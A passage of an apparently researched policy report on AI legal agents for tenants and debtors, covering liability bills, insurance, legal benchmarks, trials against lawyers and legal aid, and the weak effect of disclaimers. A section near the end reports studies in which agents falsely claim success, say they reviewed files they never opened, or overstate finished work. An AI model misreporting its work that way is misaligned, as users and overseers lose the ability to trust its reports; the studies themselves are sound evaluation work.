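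The law would only stop the tenant's company from arguing that its agent chose the wrong date by itself. She would still have to prove every part of her claim, and the company could still argue that she would have lost anyway or should have read the summons. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, had worried that the bill would keep out such evidence, but the final text expressly allows it. The law also would not clearly defeat OpenAI's argument in the Nippon Life case, because OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot intend anything, not that it acted independently.

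The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would widen liability by treating AI systems as products under federal law and letting people sue their makers. Its definition of harm appears to include financial injury, which would remove one of the tenant's main obstacles. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the session ends in January 2027.

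SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would instead have given a company a presumption against liability if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its AI system. That could encourage testing if the certifier looked for missed deadlines and omitted defences. If the certifier checked only general safety, the tenant would have to overcome a presumption based on tests unrelated to her case. New York's chatbot bill no longer includes a right for injured people to sue.

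### Insurance and free tools

A right to compensation is worth little if the company has no money, as in the Air AI case. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, and insurers would have reason to ask for test results before setting a price. But few insurers have much experience of how often legal agents fail, and some avoid AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

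The cost would depend on how often agents make provable mistakes. Suppose 10,000 tenants use an agent in a year and one in 1,000 has a valid claim for $6,800. Payments would total $68,000, or $6.80 per user, before legal and administrative costs. A company charging $20 a month could afford that. If one user in 100 had a valid claim, the cost would be $68 per user, and the company would probably have to raise its price or improve the agent.

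The strongest objection to making providers pay is that even $68,000 a year might be too much for a charity that gives its tool away. The makers of general chatbots could stop them from answering legal questions. *Architectural Negligence* supports something close to that, since it identifies ChatGPT's defect as a failure to refuse. But most defendants in debt and eviction cases have no lawyer to consult after a chatbot refuses. The tenant in the example was harmed by relying on an agent for a task it could not do, but another tenant might have missed the deadline without one.

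Supporters can reply that someone already pays for these mistakes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* asks whether users with little technical expertise should carry risks they could not have foreseen. A tool that seems free may be expensive for the few people whose cases it ruins, who are usually less able to afford the loss than a software company.

Lawmakers could limit the burden. Massachusetts generally caps a charity's liability at $20,000 when the harm arises from its charitable work, and a state could set a similar limit for free legal tools. It could also require a fixed payment for mistakes that are easy to verify, such as a missed deadline or a filing in the wrong court, and leave disputes about strategy to ordinary lawsuits. The fixed payment would go to some people with hopeless cases and would be less than people with strong cases had lost. But if it were $1,000,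 due within a month, the tenant could put it towards moving costs without having to prove that she would have won.

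## How well AI performs legal work, and compared with whom

The five views on governing legal agents depend on how often the agents make costly mistakes, which is also the first thing an insurer would ask when setting a price for one. If serious mistakes are rare, a licence requirement mostly keeps help away from people who need it. If they are common and hard to notice, honest advertising and free choice do little to protect users.

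Nobody yet has a figure for how well AI agents handle real legal disputes. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on exams, research questions and scripted conversations, which are easier to grade than real cases. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) warned that the tasks where AI would change the legal profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, which makes people too optimistic about AI's ability to do them.

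### The bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, pointed out the following year that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile among July candidates and, among people who passed, at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

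The first figure had already spread widely. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, argue that the press coverage presented chatbots to the public as able to answer legal questions.

Newer models would presumably score higher, but the bar exam doesn't require candidates to question a client or meet a filing deadline, and states require more than a pass from human candidates too.

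### Research and multi-step tasks

Commercial legal research tools also did badly in an early test, hallucinating on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Drozdov and colleagues, who work at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, have since built a harder test. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote 413 questions about US law, each with a list of required points. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every point and its citations check out. The agents could search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours per question.

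Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, getting 42.9% of the answers fully right. It earned 85.4% of the available points, so many of its failures were nearly complete answers. But someone without a lawyer would struggle to notice one missing exception in an otherwise good answer. Across all 13 models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one of the most important points. Opus 4.8 got only 8.7% fully right when it had to answer in a single attempt without search tools, so a chatbot that answers from memory is much less reliable than one that looks things up.

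On Vals AI's public leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best score had risen to 55.77% by 5 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with three other models within half a point. It took nearly 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max, one of those three, took about five minutes and cost 59 cents. A charity could therefore afford AI legal research close to the best available.

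Scores varied widely by area of law. The models averaged 48.8% on health questions but only 26.3% on immigration and 15.9% on family law, where many people have no lawyer. The best family-law score was 45.5%. The immigration and family-law averages are rough because the leaderboard has only 11 immigration questions and 22 family-law questions. It has no separate category for housing or consumer debt.

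Agents do worse when they have to produce finished work from a file of documents. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on a benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. The benchmark has 120 tasks in areas such as mergers, litigation and estates. As of 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led with every requirement met in 27.08% of tasks, although it met 96.3% of the individual requirements. Small gaps add up in long tasks, so an agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would complete only about 27% of tasks with 35 requirements.

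Five systems that appear on both leaderboards compare as follows.

| System | Research answers fully correct | Multi-step tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77% | 17.50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.81% | 27.08% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.48% | 9.17% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.12% | 18.33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.42% | 7.08% |

OpenAI's more recent GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.25% of the multi-step tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5%. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to how well it does legal work. Its age is also a poor guide, since GPT-6 Astra scored lower on research than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 48.08%.

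An answer to a debt lawsuit has fewer requirements than a merger file, so agents may do better at it, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for debt answers. Neither leaderboard shows how often a lawyer would meet every requirement. Lawyers who graded a sample of answers for Drozdov and colleagues agreed with one another only about 88% of the time on whether a whole answer was correct.

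### Compared with a lawyer

Vals AI's *VLAIR* study, which collected its answers in July 2025, compared AI products with lawyers. A US law firm supplied lawyers who had research experience. They had two weeks to answer 200 questions without generative AI. Three legal research products and ChatGPT answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for sources and 10% for presentation.

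The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products, but they did better on sources. The lawyers scored highest on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that needed context or judgement, and fewer of their answers scored zero. Their answers were shorter, which may have lost them marks for leaving out points on the graders' lists.

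Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 150 questions, and lost by 9 points where the lawyers did better. Those figures would put the AI about 21 points ahead overall, not 5 to 9, so at least one of the margins probably covers only some of the questions.

The study is still good evidence that AI can match competent lawyers at answering a well-formed research question. It is weaker evidence about products in general, because companies chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Large firms such as Paul Weiss contributed the questions, which may have little in common with those in an eviction hearing. In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers beat the AI tools at editing contracts and searching company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking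 Study Against Human Lawyers*.

Other researchers have run randomised trials of how AI affects the work of people with legal training. In the first, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Later tools helped more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared students using o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, with students using Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. A third group had no AI. The sample was 127 students from two universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved work quality, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. Vincent AI did this without adding hallucinations.

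A more recent trial at the University of Minnesota also tested how AI affects students' own reasoning. About 100 students wrote a memo summarising the law, answered questions about it, wrote a second memo applying it to a client's problem, and then revised that memo. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, one group had AI for the first and last tasks, and the other only for the last. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, and that the students who had used it still did better on the middle two tasks, which everyone completed without AI. In the final revision, AI often improved weaker drafts but made some of the stronger ones worse.

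These trials support services in which a lawyer uses AI or checks its drafts, as SoloSuit's lawyers do, though the Minnesota result suggests that a lawyer should not accept every change the AI proposes. They are much weaker evidence about a tenant working alone. Even if AI helps weak students most, it may not help laypeople even more, because a weak law student knows what a defence is and can tell when a draft has ignored the question.

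### Questions from ordinary people

Escher and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to laypeople's legal problems. They took 65 court cases in which a judge had ruled on whether someone practised law without a licence. The cases involved immigration, foreclosure, bankruptcy, personal injury and family matters. The researchers rewrote each case as a first-person account with three requests, such as drafting a document, and sent these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026.

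By one count, 58.4% of 26,910 replies from AI models contained legal advice that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models gave more of it. The rate for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was 35.6 percentage points higher than for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. About 81% of replies suggested contacting a lawyer or legal aid, but the models did this less often after the first message.

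These figures measure how willing the models are to give advice, regardless of its quality. To judge quality, Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each, and the lawyers found serious gaps. Two chatbots advising on a car accident did not ask about neurological injuries, although injured people tend to mention only broken bones. Models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy to homeowners who wanted to stop a foreclosure sale. One lawyer objected that the first step should be to learn about the homeowner's finances, because selling the house might leave them better off. Another said some lists of immigration documents were incomplete, which could lead to a refused application.

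The review was small, and the lawyers saw no answers from a human adviser for comparison. The users' later messages were scripted, so a chatbot that asked about a homeowner's finances would not have received a reply. The reviewers could still fairly fault the chatbots that never asked.

The Tenants' Union of NSW, which advises renters in the Australian state of New South Wales, ran a test that shows ordinary errors more clearly. It told ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that a landlord who wanted to move back in had given 41 days' notice by text, and asked when the renter had to leave. All three made mistakes about the documents the landlord must provide. ChatGPT and Copilot also implied that the notice period is always 90 days, when it is 60 for some renters on short fixed terms. Both periods are longer than 41 days, so a renter would have been right to object to the notice but might have argued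 for the wrong date. The test used only one question, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

A much larger test covers public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions with answers based on British government guidance. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models gave many correct answers but did worse on specialised questions and rarely flagged gaps in their knowledge. Unflagged gaps are dangerous in a benefits claim, where an unusual family or immigration status can change the answer. The models tested, which included Claude 4.5 Haiku and ChatGPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at flagging such gaps.

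### Facts that people leave out

One of Vals AI's sample questions concerns a Virginia haulage company that stopped paying for its leased trailers after their refrigeration failed. The question includes the fact that the finance company showed the haulier its contract with the manufacturer before the haulier signed the lease. This helps to make the deal a "finance lease", under which the haulier has to keep paying for broken trailers. The lawyer who wrote the question knew that this fact mattered, but a haulier asking ChatGPT would probably have mentioned only the refrigeration.

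Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured this problem with 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students. Each read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered decisive, and the others included 68.1%. The sample is tiny, and someone living through a dispute knows it far better than a student who has just read about it. But that person also has more irrelevant detail to choose from, and may prefer to leave out facts that look bad.

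Zhang and colleagues tested AI models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 432 Chinese court judgments, each rewritten as two consultations, one complete and one missing key facts. The models had to predict how the court had decided each claim. Even when they could ask follow-up questions, their predictions from the incomplete consultations were on average 23.84% worse than from the complete ones. Part of the trouble was that the models did not always ask useful questions. When required to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked about something relevant within two attempts in 74% of cases.

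In an earlier pilot by the same team, three models alerted the user to missing essential facts in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases, and often went straight to a prediction. Chinese civil procedure differs from American procedure, and another AI model simulated the users in the main test, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the basic problem probably does. In a Czech experiment described in *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 people sent 3,847 queries to GPT-4 through the legal services group Frank Bold, and about 70% contained no facts about the user's case.

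A company can reduce this risk by having its agent ask a fixed list of questions before drafting anything, much like the list in Upsolve's guide for its volunteers. A benchmark that supplies all the facts would not show whether the agent had such a list, so a layperson can learn little from a high score on it.

### Compared with a legal-aid worker

Most studies in this area test whether AI helps legal workers, not whether it could replace them. In a month-long field study of 91 legal-aid professionals, 90% said that generative AI had made them more productive, according to Law360. That figure is self-reported and doesn't measure the quality of their work.

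In a trial, Nava, a company that builds software for public agencies, gave 125 benefits caseworkers hypothetical client questions along with answers from an AI chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. In Nava's 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, use of the chatbot tended to decline over time, so good results in a trial may not last in a busy office.

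*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes tests, with public defenders in New Jersey, of an AI tool that answered legal questions directly and a search tool for case law. The defenders found neither accurate enough or easy enough to check, so the researchers concentrated instead on helping them search their office's past briefs, which the defenders already trusted.

AI does better at working out what kind of help a caller needs, a narrow task that takes up a lot of legal-aid staff's time. *That's So FETCH* (2025) tested a combination of low-cost models on 419 real queries to a non-profit lawyer referral service. The system's top two guesses included the right category 97.37% of the time. The result is impressive, but a misdirected caller can usually try again, which may not be possible after filing the wrong defence.

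None of these studies gave similar clients either an AI agent or a legal-aid worker and compared the results. An agent can answer at midnight and has no waiting list, while a good caseworker will notice that a tenant asking about late rent has also lost a benefit that would have covered it, but nobody has measured which of these advantages matters more.

### Compared with no help

Testing the argument that imperfect help is better than none requires comparing people who used AI with similar people who had no help. That comparison is hard to make because few people who use AI rely on it alone. In the British survey by the charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, 233 people had used a chatbot for a legal dispute. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that only 6% of them had relied on it alone. They used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared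 with 1.9 for other people with disputes. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have contacted an advice charity or a helpline.

The survey cannot show whether people went without a solicitor because of the chatbot or because they could not afford one. JUSTICE has not yet assessed the quality of the chatbots' replies. The findings may also differ for American debt defendants, most of whom never respond to the lawsuit.

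AI might do more good for defendants who never respond if the court uses it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps a reviewer check a debt collector's papers before the court enters a default judgment. In a randomised trial, people who used the tool were faster and more accurate. A court with such a tool could catch an unsupported claim even if the defendant never responded, but it could not raise a defence that only the defendant knows about, such as having already paid.

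Court records give a rough indication of how well AI helps people who represent themselves. Federal case outcomes for people without lawyers have hardly changed since AI tools became common, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, but these figures do not distinguish people who used AI from those who did not.

### Negotiating against a stronger agent

All of these comparisons leave out the opponent, who can buy an AI agent too. A debt collector with thousands of accounts can afford a better agent than most of the people it pursues can.

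*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI agents bargain with each other over consumer purchases. Larger Qwen models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers than smaller ones did. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model, closed more deals than average but on worse terms. A debt-settlement service could likewise advertise a high rate of completed settlements that its agent achieved by accepting worse terms.

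*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in a supply chain. When both models came from the same family, the more capable one took a larger share of the gains, whichever side it was on. Capability could shift the split by about 17 percentage points, and patience could shift it by about 40. Between models from different companies, the more capable model did not reliably win.

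The finding on patience may be worse for debtors than the finding on capability, because a debtor with two weeks to answer a lawsuit cannot wait and the collector can. Filing an answer on time would change that by removing the threat of a quick default judgment, but a better agent would not. Filing the answer before bargaining may therefore matter as much as how well the agent bargains.

These experiments involved sales, where a buyer who walks away from a bad price loses only the purchase. A debtor who walks away may end up with a court judgment and deductions from their wages. Without help, though, most debtors would have to deal with a trained collector by phone, and a weak agent might still do better than a frightened person at the end of a working day.

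*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent for everyone and a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would be of little use in a lawsuit, because defendants do not choose who sues them.

### A trial measured by case outcomes

A randomised trial with real defendants could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who had just received papers in a debt or eviction case and use a lottery to offer each one an AI agent, a legal-aid worker, or the court's usual form and website. Legal-aid offices already turn people away, so a lottery for the available places would not reduce the help they give.

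More than a decade ago, Harvard researchers randomly offered tenants in a Massachusetts court either a lawyer or more limited help. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered limited help.

The main results would come from court records and a follow-up a year later. Researchers would check whether each person responded by the deadline, whether the court entered a default judgment, how much the person paid, and whether a tenant still had the home. They would have to count everyone offered the app, including people who never opened it. Otherwise, the determination of the people who used the agent would make it look more effective than it is.

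Some people in the group without extra help would use ChatGPT anyway. The trial should let them and record it, because having no extra help now includes being able to use ChatGPT. Independent lawyers should also interview a sample from each group and judge whether each person had a good defence, without knowing what help that person had. That would show whether an agent mainly helps people with good defences or mainly adds hopeless filings for opponents and judges to deal with.

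If people with the agent lost by default less often and kept more money than people with only the court's form, a rule that took the agent away would be hard to justify. If they did worse, supporters of licensing would have the evidence of harm they have usually lacked. If the agent helped but the legal-aid worker helped far more, a state might permit the agent if it refers the most serious cases to a person.

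Stanford University (2026) has begun work of this kind. Its researchers are running a randomised trial, and a new grant will pay for up to three years of testing in real settings. Their project starts from court procedures, which they blame for much of the problem, rather than from AI agents. The best score on Vals AI's research benchmark rose by about 13 points within months, so a company would probably replace its agent before a three-year trial ended. Such a trial would still measure how defendants fare with only the court's form or with a legal-aid worker, and researchers could compare later agents with both.

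## What users are told, and what they believe

A trial could show how well an agent performs, but the result would protect people only if they heard about it and acted on it. Advertising law works only if users understand what companies claim, and permits that depend on disclaimers, such as Colorado's, also require users to understand the warnings. Researchers have seldom tested how people respond to claims and warnings about legal products, so much of the evidence concerns health advice and personal disputes.

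### Trust in legal advice from AI

Surveys give very different impressions of how much people trust AI with legal questions. Law360's *Trust In Legal AI Hinges On Human Oversight, Survey Says* (2025) covers a poll of over 4,000 British and American consumers for Robin AI, a legal software company. Only 4% would trust AI on its own, and almost 70% would prefer a traditional lawyer. But *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in which 63% to 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including legal matters.

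These results are compatible, since someone may prefer a lawyer, trust a chatbot somewhat, and use the chatbot because the lawyer costs too much. Enock and Margetts probably overstate trust among the general public. In their sample, 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of British people who had used one in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

People's reactions to actual advice are more informative than their general opinions. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed each of 100 people in the UK short answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, half written by ChatGPT and half by lawyers. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Those who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, an effect size of 0.55, usually considered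 medium. In a repeat with 78 new people, the effect size was 0.37.

Participants who knew the source rated the AI's and the lawyers' answers about equally, mostly because the lawyers' answers scored higher when people knew a lawyer had written them. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the answers apart. Given one of each, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

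Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, so people who preferred ChatGPT's were not necessarily wrong. But in one case, following ChatGPT's advice might have led a homeowner to give up a fence unnecessarily. The homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence, and ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that rules on colour and material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas.

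ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users' accounts of AI legal advice, similarly argues that people rely on such advice because it reads like a lawyer's work and reassures them.

A claim that a professional has checked the work may influence people more than any description of the AI. In a randomised trial of skin cancer apps, *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, average trust was about 66 when AI alone made the assessment and 77 when a dermatologist was also involved. With a dermatologist involved, the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice were 1.7 times as high. Colorado allows legal products to truthfully advertise a lawyer's involvement, which could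 create similar trust among users who assume that the lawyer has read their draft.

### Whether disclaimers change behaviour

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports the most direct legal test. Over 900 people read a legal scenario, described what they would do, and then asked a chatbot for advice. Of the five groups, three saw a warning (one each for weak, medium and strong), one saw a marketing claim based on OpenAI's statements about GPT-4's bar exam score, and one saw neither. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust or reliance, though the stronger ones had modest, inconclusive effects.

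The bar exam claim did not significantly raise trust either. Users may trust a chatbot just as much without such advertising, which would weaken the case for policing it. But with roughly 180 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Some participants could also draw on earlier experience, as 21% had already used a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those had found the advice credible and acted on it.

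Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a larger experiment on personal disputes. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner that only labeled the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

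People who saw the stronger banners were still about as likely to think they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. The results are consistent with a small effect on people's belief that they were right, up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but not a large one. By Nippon Life's account, ChatGPT agreed with Graciela Dela Torre about her lawyer in much the same way, and a banner might have made her trust it slightly less without changing what she did.

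Warnings about AI mistakes may not work better on people who know the subject. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 medical students diagnosed ambiguous cases and then received advice attributed to ChatGPT that contradicted their diagnoses. A prominent warning did not change how much of the advice they took.

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which 400 Americans answered questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and made numerical estimates, both before and after seeing AI advice. Half of the advice was bad. When each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem, people were better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the LSAT questions, but not on the estimates. The reminder did not significantly improve scores on either task.

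This disclaimer might have helped on LSAT questions because its wording was different. It asked people to do something with the answer in front of them, while a notice that chatbots make mistakes leaves them to guess which answer is wrong. But LSAT participants could work through the argument again, whereas a tenant cannot work out a filing deadline without knowing the rule. Participants also answered only two questions each, and people who see the same reminder for weeks may learn to ignore it.

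*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Citing sources helped people reject wrong answers by making them easier to check, while explanations without sources could make people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. A legal agent would therefore probably help users more by linking to the court's rule on deadlines than by explaining its calculation at length.

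Chatbots may also be giving fewer warnings over time. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. Legal answers may differ, since Escher and colleagues found that most replies to their legal scenarios still suggested a lawyer or legal aid.

### Low literacy, limited English and stress

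These studies provide little evidence about the people who may need warnings most. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* and the study by Schneiders and colleagues both recruited only fluent English speakers. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 89% of respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

In the medical survey *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about symptoms, five of them inaccurate. People trusted the accurate replies much more, but 11% to 36% of them rated each inaccurate reply as accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, though everyone saw the same replies in the same order, which makes a disclaimer's effect hard to isolate. Trust in the replies was not significantly linked to people's confidence in understanding health information, but only six of the 115 lacked that confidence,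 so the survey provides almost no evidence about people with low health literacy.

There is better evidence that some users are distressed than of how distress affects them. JUSTICE collected real conversations from 77 people who had used chatbots in legal disputes, and some of them were frightened about court or asked for emotional support. At least one told the chatbot they felt "lost and powerless". People in that state may want reassurance more than a warning. But the experiments mostly asked calm volunteers about invented problems, and did not test how people respond to a disclaimer when their court date is a few days away.

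Users who read English with difficulty could be misled more easily, and a disclaimer would not fix that. If people with good English mistook ChatGPT's dense prose for quality, these users are even less able to judge it. Translating the warning and the advice would help, but the court papers and the form would usually still be in English.

### What agents report about their own work

Nobody seems to have measured how reliably legal agents describe their own work, but researchers have studied agents in customer service and software.

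Agents often overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict their success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made after the work was finished were not reliably better than those made beforehand. Agents told to look for mistakes gave the most realistic estimates, so a user might learn more by asking an agent what is wrong with a draft than by asking whether it is ready.

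Agents also report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730, and in 36% of those they told the customer that the job was done. One agent confirmed a return request that did not exist. About 6% of all conversations ended with a false report of success.

When agents failed at airline and shop tasks, they falsely reported success 45% to 47% of the time. In phone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they did so in only 3% of failures. Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to prove that checking made the difference.

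*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models on a task closer to legal work. The agents had to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or a set of mathematical proofs, and report how they had done it. Each collection was short enough for the model to handle at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 attempts, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file counted as opening it.

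In 80.4% of the reviews where the agent hadn't opened every file, it misled the user by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted problems about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Newer models may do better, but the task is much like giving an agent a lease, 40 emails and photos of three notices, where the unread file could be the email in which the landlord agreed to accept the rent late.

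An agent's successful steps can also make an unfinished job look finished. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had put its changes somewhere other than where the user had specified. A legal agent could do the equivalent by drafting a sound answer and sending it to the wrong court.

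A defendant who wrongly believes that an agent has filed an answer may find out only when a default judgment arrives, and by then it may be too late to fix. Similar mistakes are easier to catch in programming or shopping, because a programmer can open the file and a shopper will eventually notice that no refund has arrived. The best protection is evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the court's filing receipt or a call to the clerk. A second AI system may not be an adequate check. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents in the customer-service conversations had succeeded, and none did much better than guessing, partly because they took confident closing messages as proof.

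According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its own models. A company that builds a legal agent on one of these models can hardly argue that it had no reason to check for false reports of success.

### Advertising and terms of use

Terms of use often describe a more limited product than the one people think they are using. OpenAI publicised GPT-4's bar exam score, and in the Nippon Life case it calls ChatGPT a tool that improves access to justice. In its usage policies, however, it tells people not to use its services for tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. OpenAI changed the wording in October 2025, and some lawyers interpreted the change as a ban. But according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability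 Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT "still produces legal advice including draft contracts, if asked".

A tenant who asks ChatGPT whether the landlord gave enough notice may get a detailed answer and break OpenAI's rules by asking. If the answer is wrong, OpenAI can cite those rules. Few tenants will know about them, because people rarely read online terms.

Smaller companies use the same contrast to sell their own products. *Can ChatGPT Give You Legal Advice in 2026?*, from the company that sells AI Lawyer, warns that ChatGPT "holds no license in any state" and "owes you no duty of care". AI Lawyer has no licence either, since no state licenses software. A ban on false claims to hold a licence might not cover a product name, but a worried reader could easily take the name to mean that the product is licensed.

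### Small print and a clear warning

Critics of disclaimers argue, much as the FTC's 1983 statement does, that small print may not correct the impression left by a prominent claim. People have already typed in their problem by the time they reach the terms. The claim is usually specific, such as "court-ready documents", while the warning is a general one about mistakes. The agent may contradict the warning by telling the user that it has checked everything. The FTC's 2026 draft on AI accuracy objects to undisclosed distortion, so it has the same weakness as disclaimers if companies can satisfy it with disclosures nobody reads.

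One view is that adults can weigh a clear warning. *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, proposes a prominent notice before the conversation starts, telling people that the chatbot is not a licensed professional and that they should not rely on it for legal advice. People could then "decide for themselves". Congress could make the notice a condition of legal protection for AI companies.

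The argument for warnings is stronger than the experiments suggest, because a warning can succeed without changing behaviour. Someone who understands that a chatbot may be wrong, and has nobody else to ask, can sensibly follow its advice anyway. If the warning frightened them into doing nothing, they would default. But the argument is much weaker if they still believe that a lawyer has checked the draft or that the deadline is certain.

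People can also weigh only the risks they know about. The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, asked a public panel about AI legal tools. The board's *AI in Legal Services* (2026) concludes that consumers cannot resolve some trade-offs themselves, such as how much difference in quality to accept before outcomes become unfair.

### A test of the warning

An experiment could settle much of this dispute if it measured whether people acted on good advice and rejected bad advice, not just whether they trusted the agent less. Researchers would give people realistic court papers, a short time limit and an agent that gave correct advice on half of the deadlines and defences. They would recruit through court help centres as well as online, and include people with limited literacy and people using the agent in another language. Afterwards, they would tell all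 participants which advice was wrong.

Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of five versions of the product:

- no advertising and no warning
- a claim that the agent does a lawyer's work
- the same claim with a disclaimer in the terms of use
- the same claim with a prominent general warning before the conversation
- the same claim with a specific warning at the risky step, such as "confirm this date with the clerk", beside the phone number

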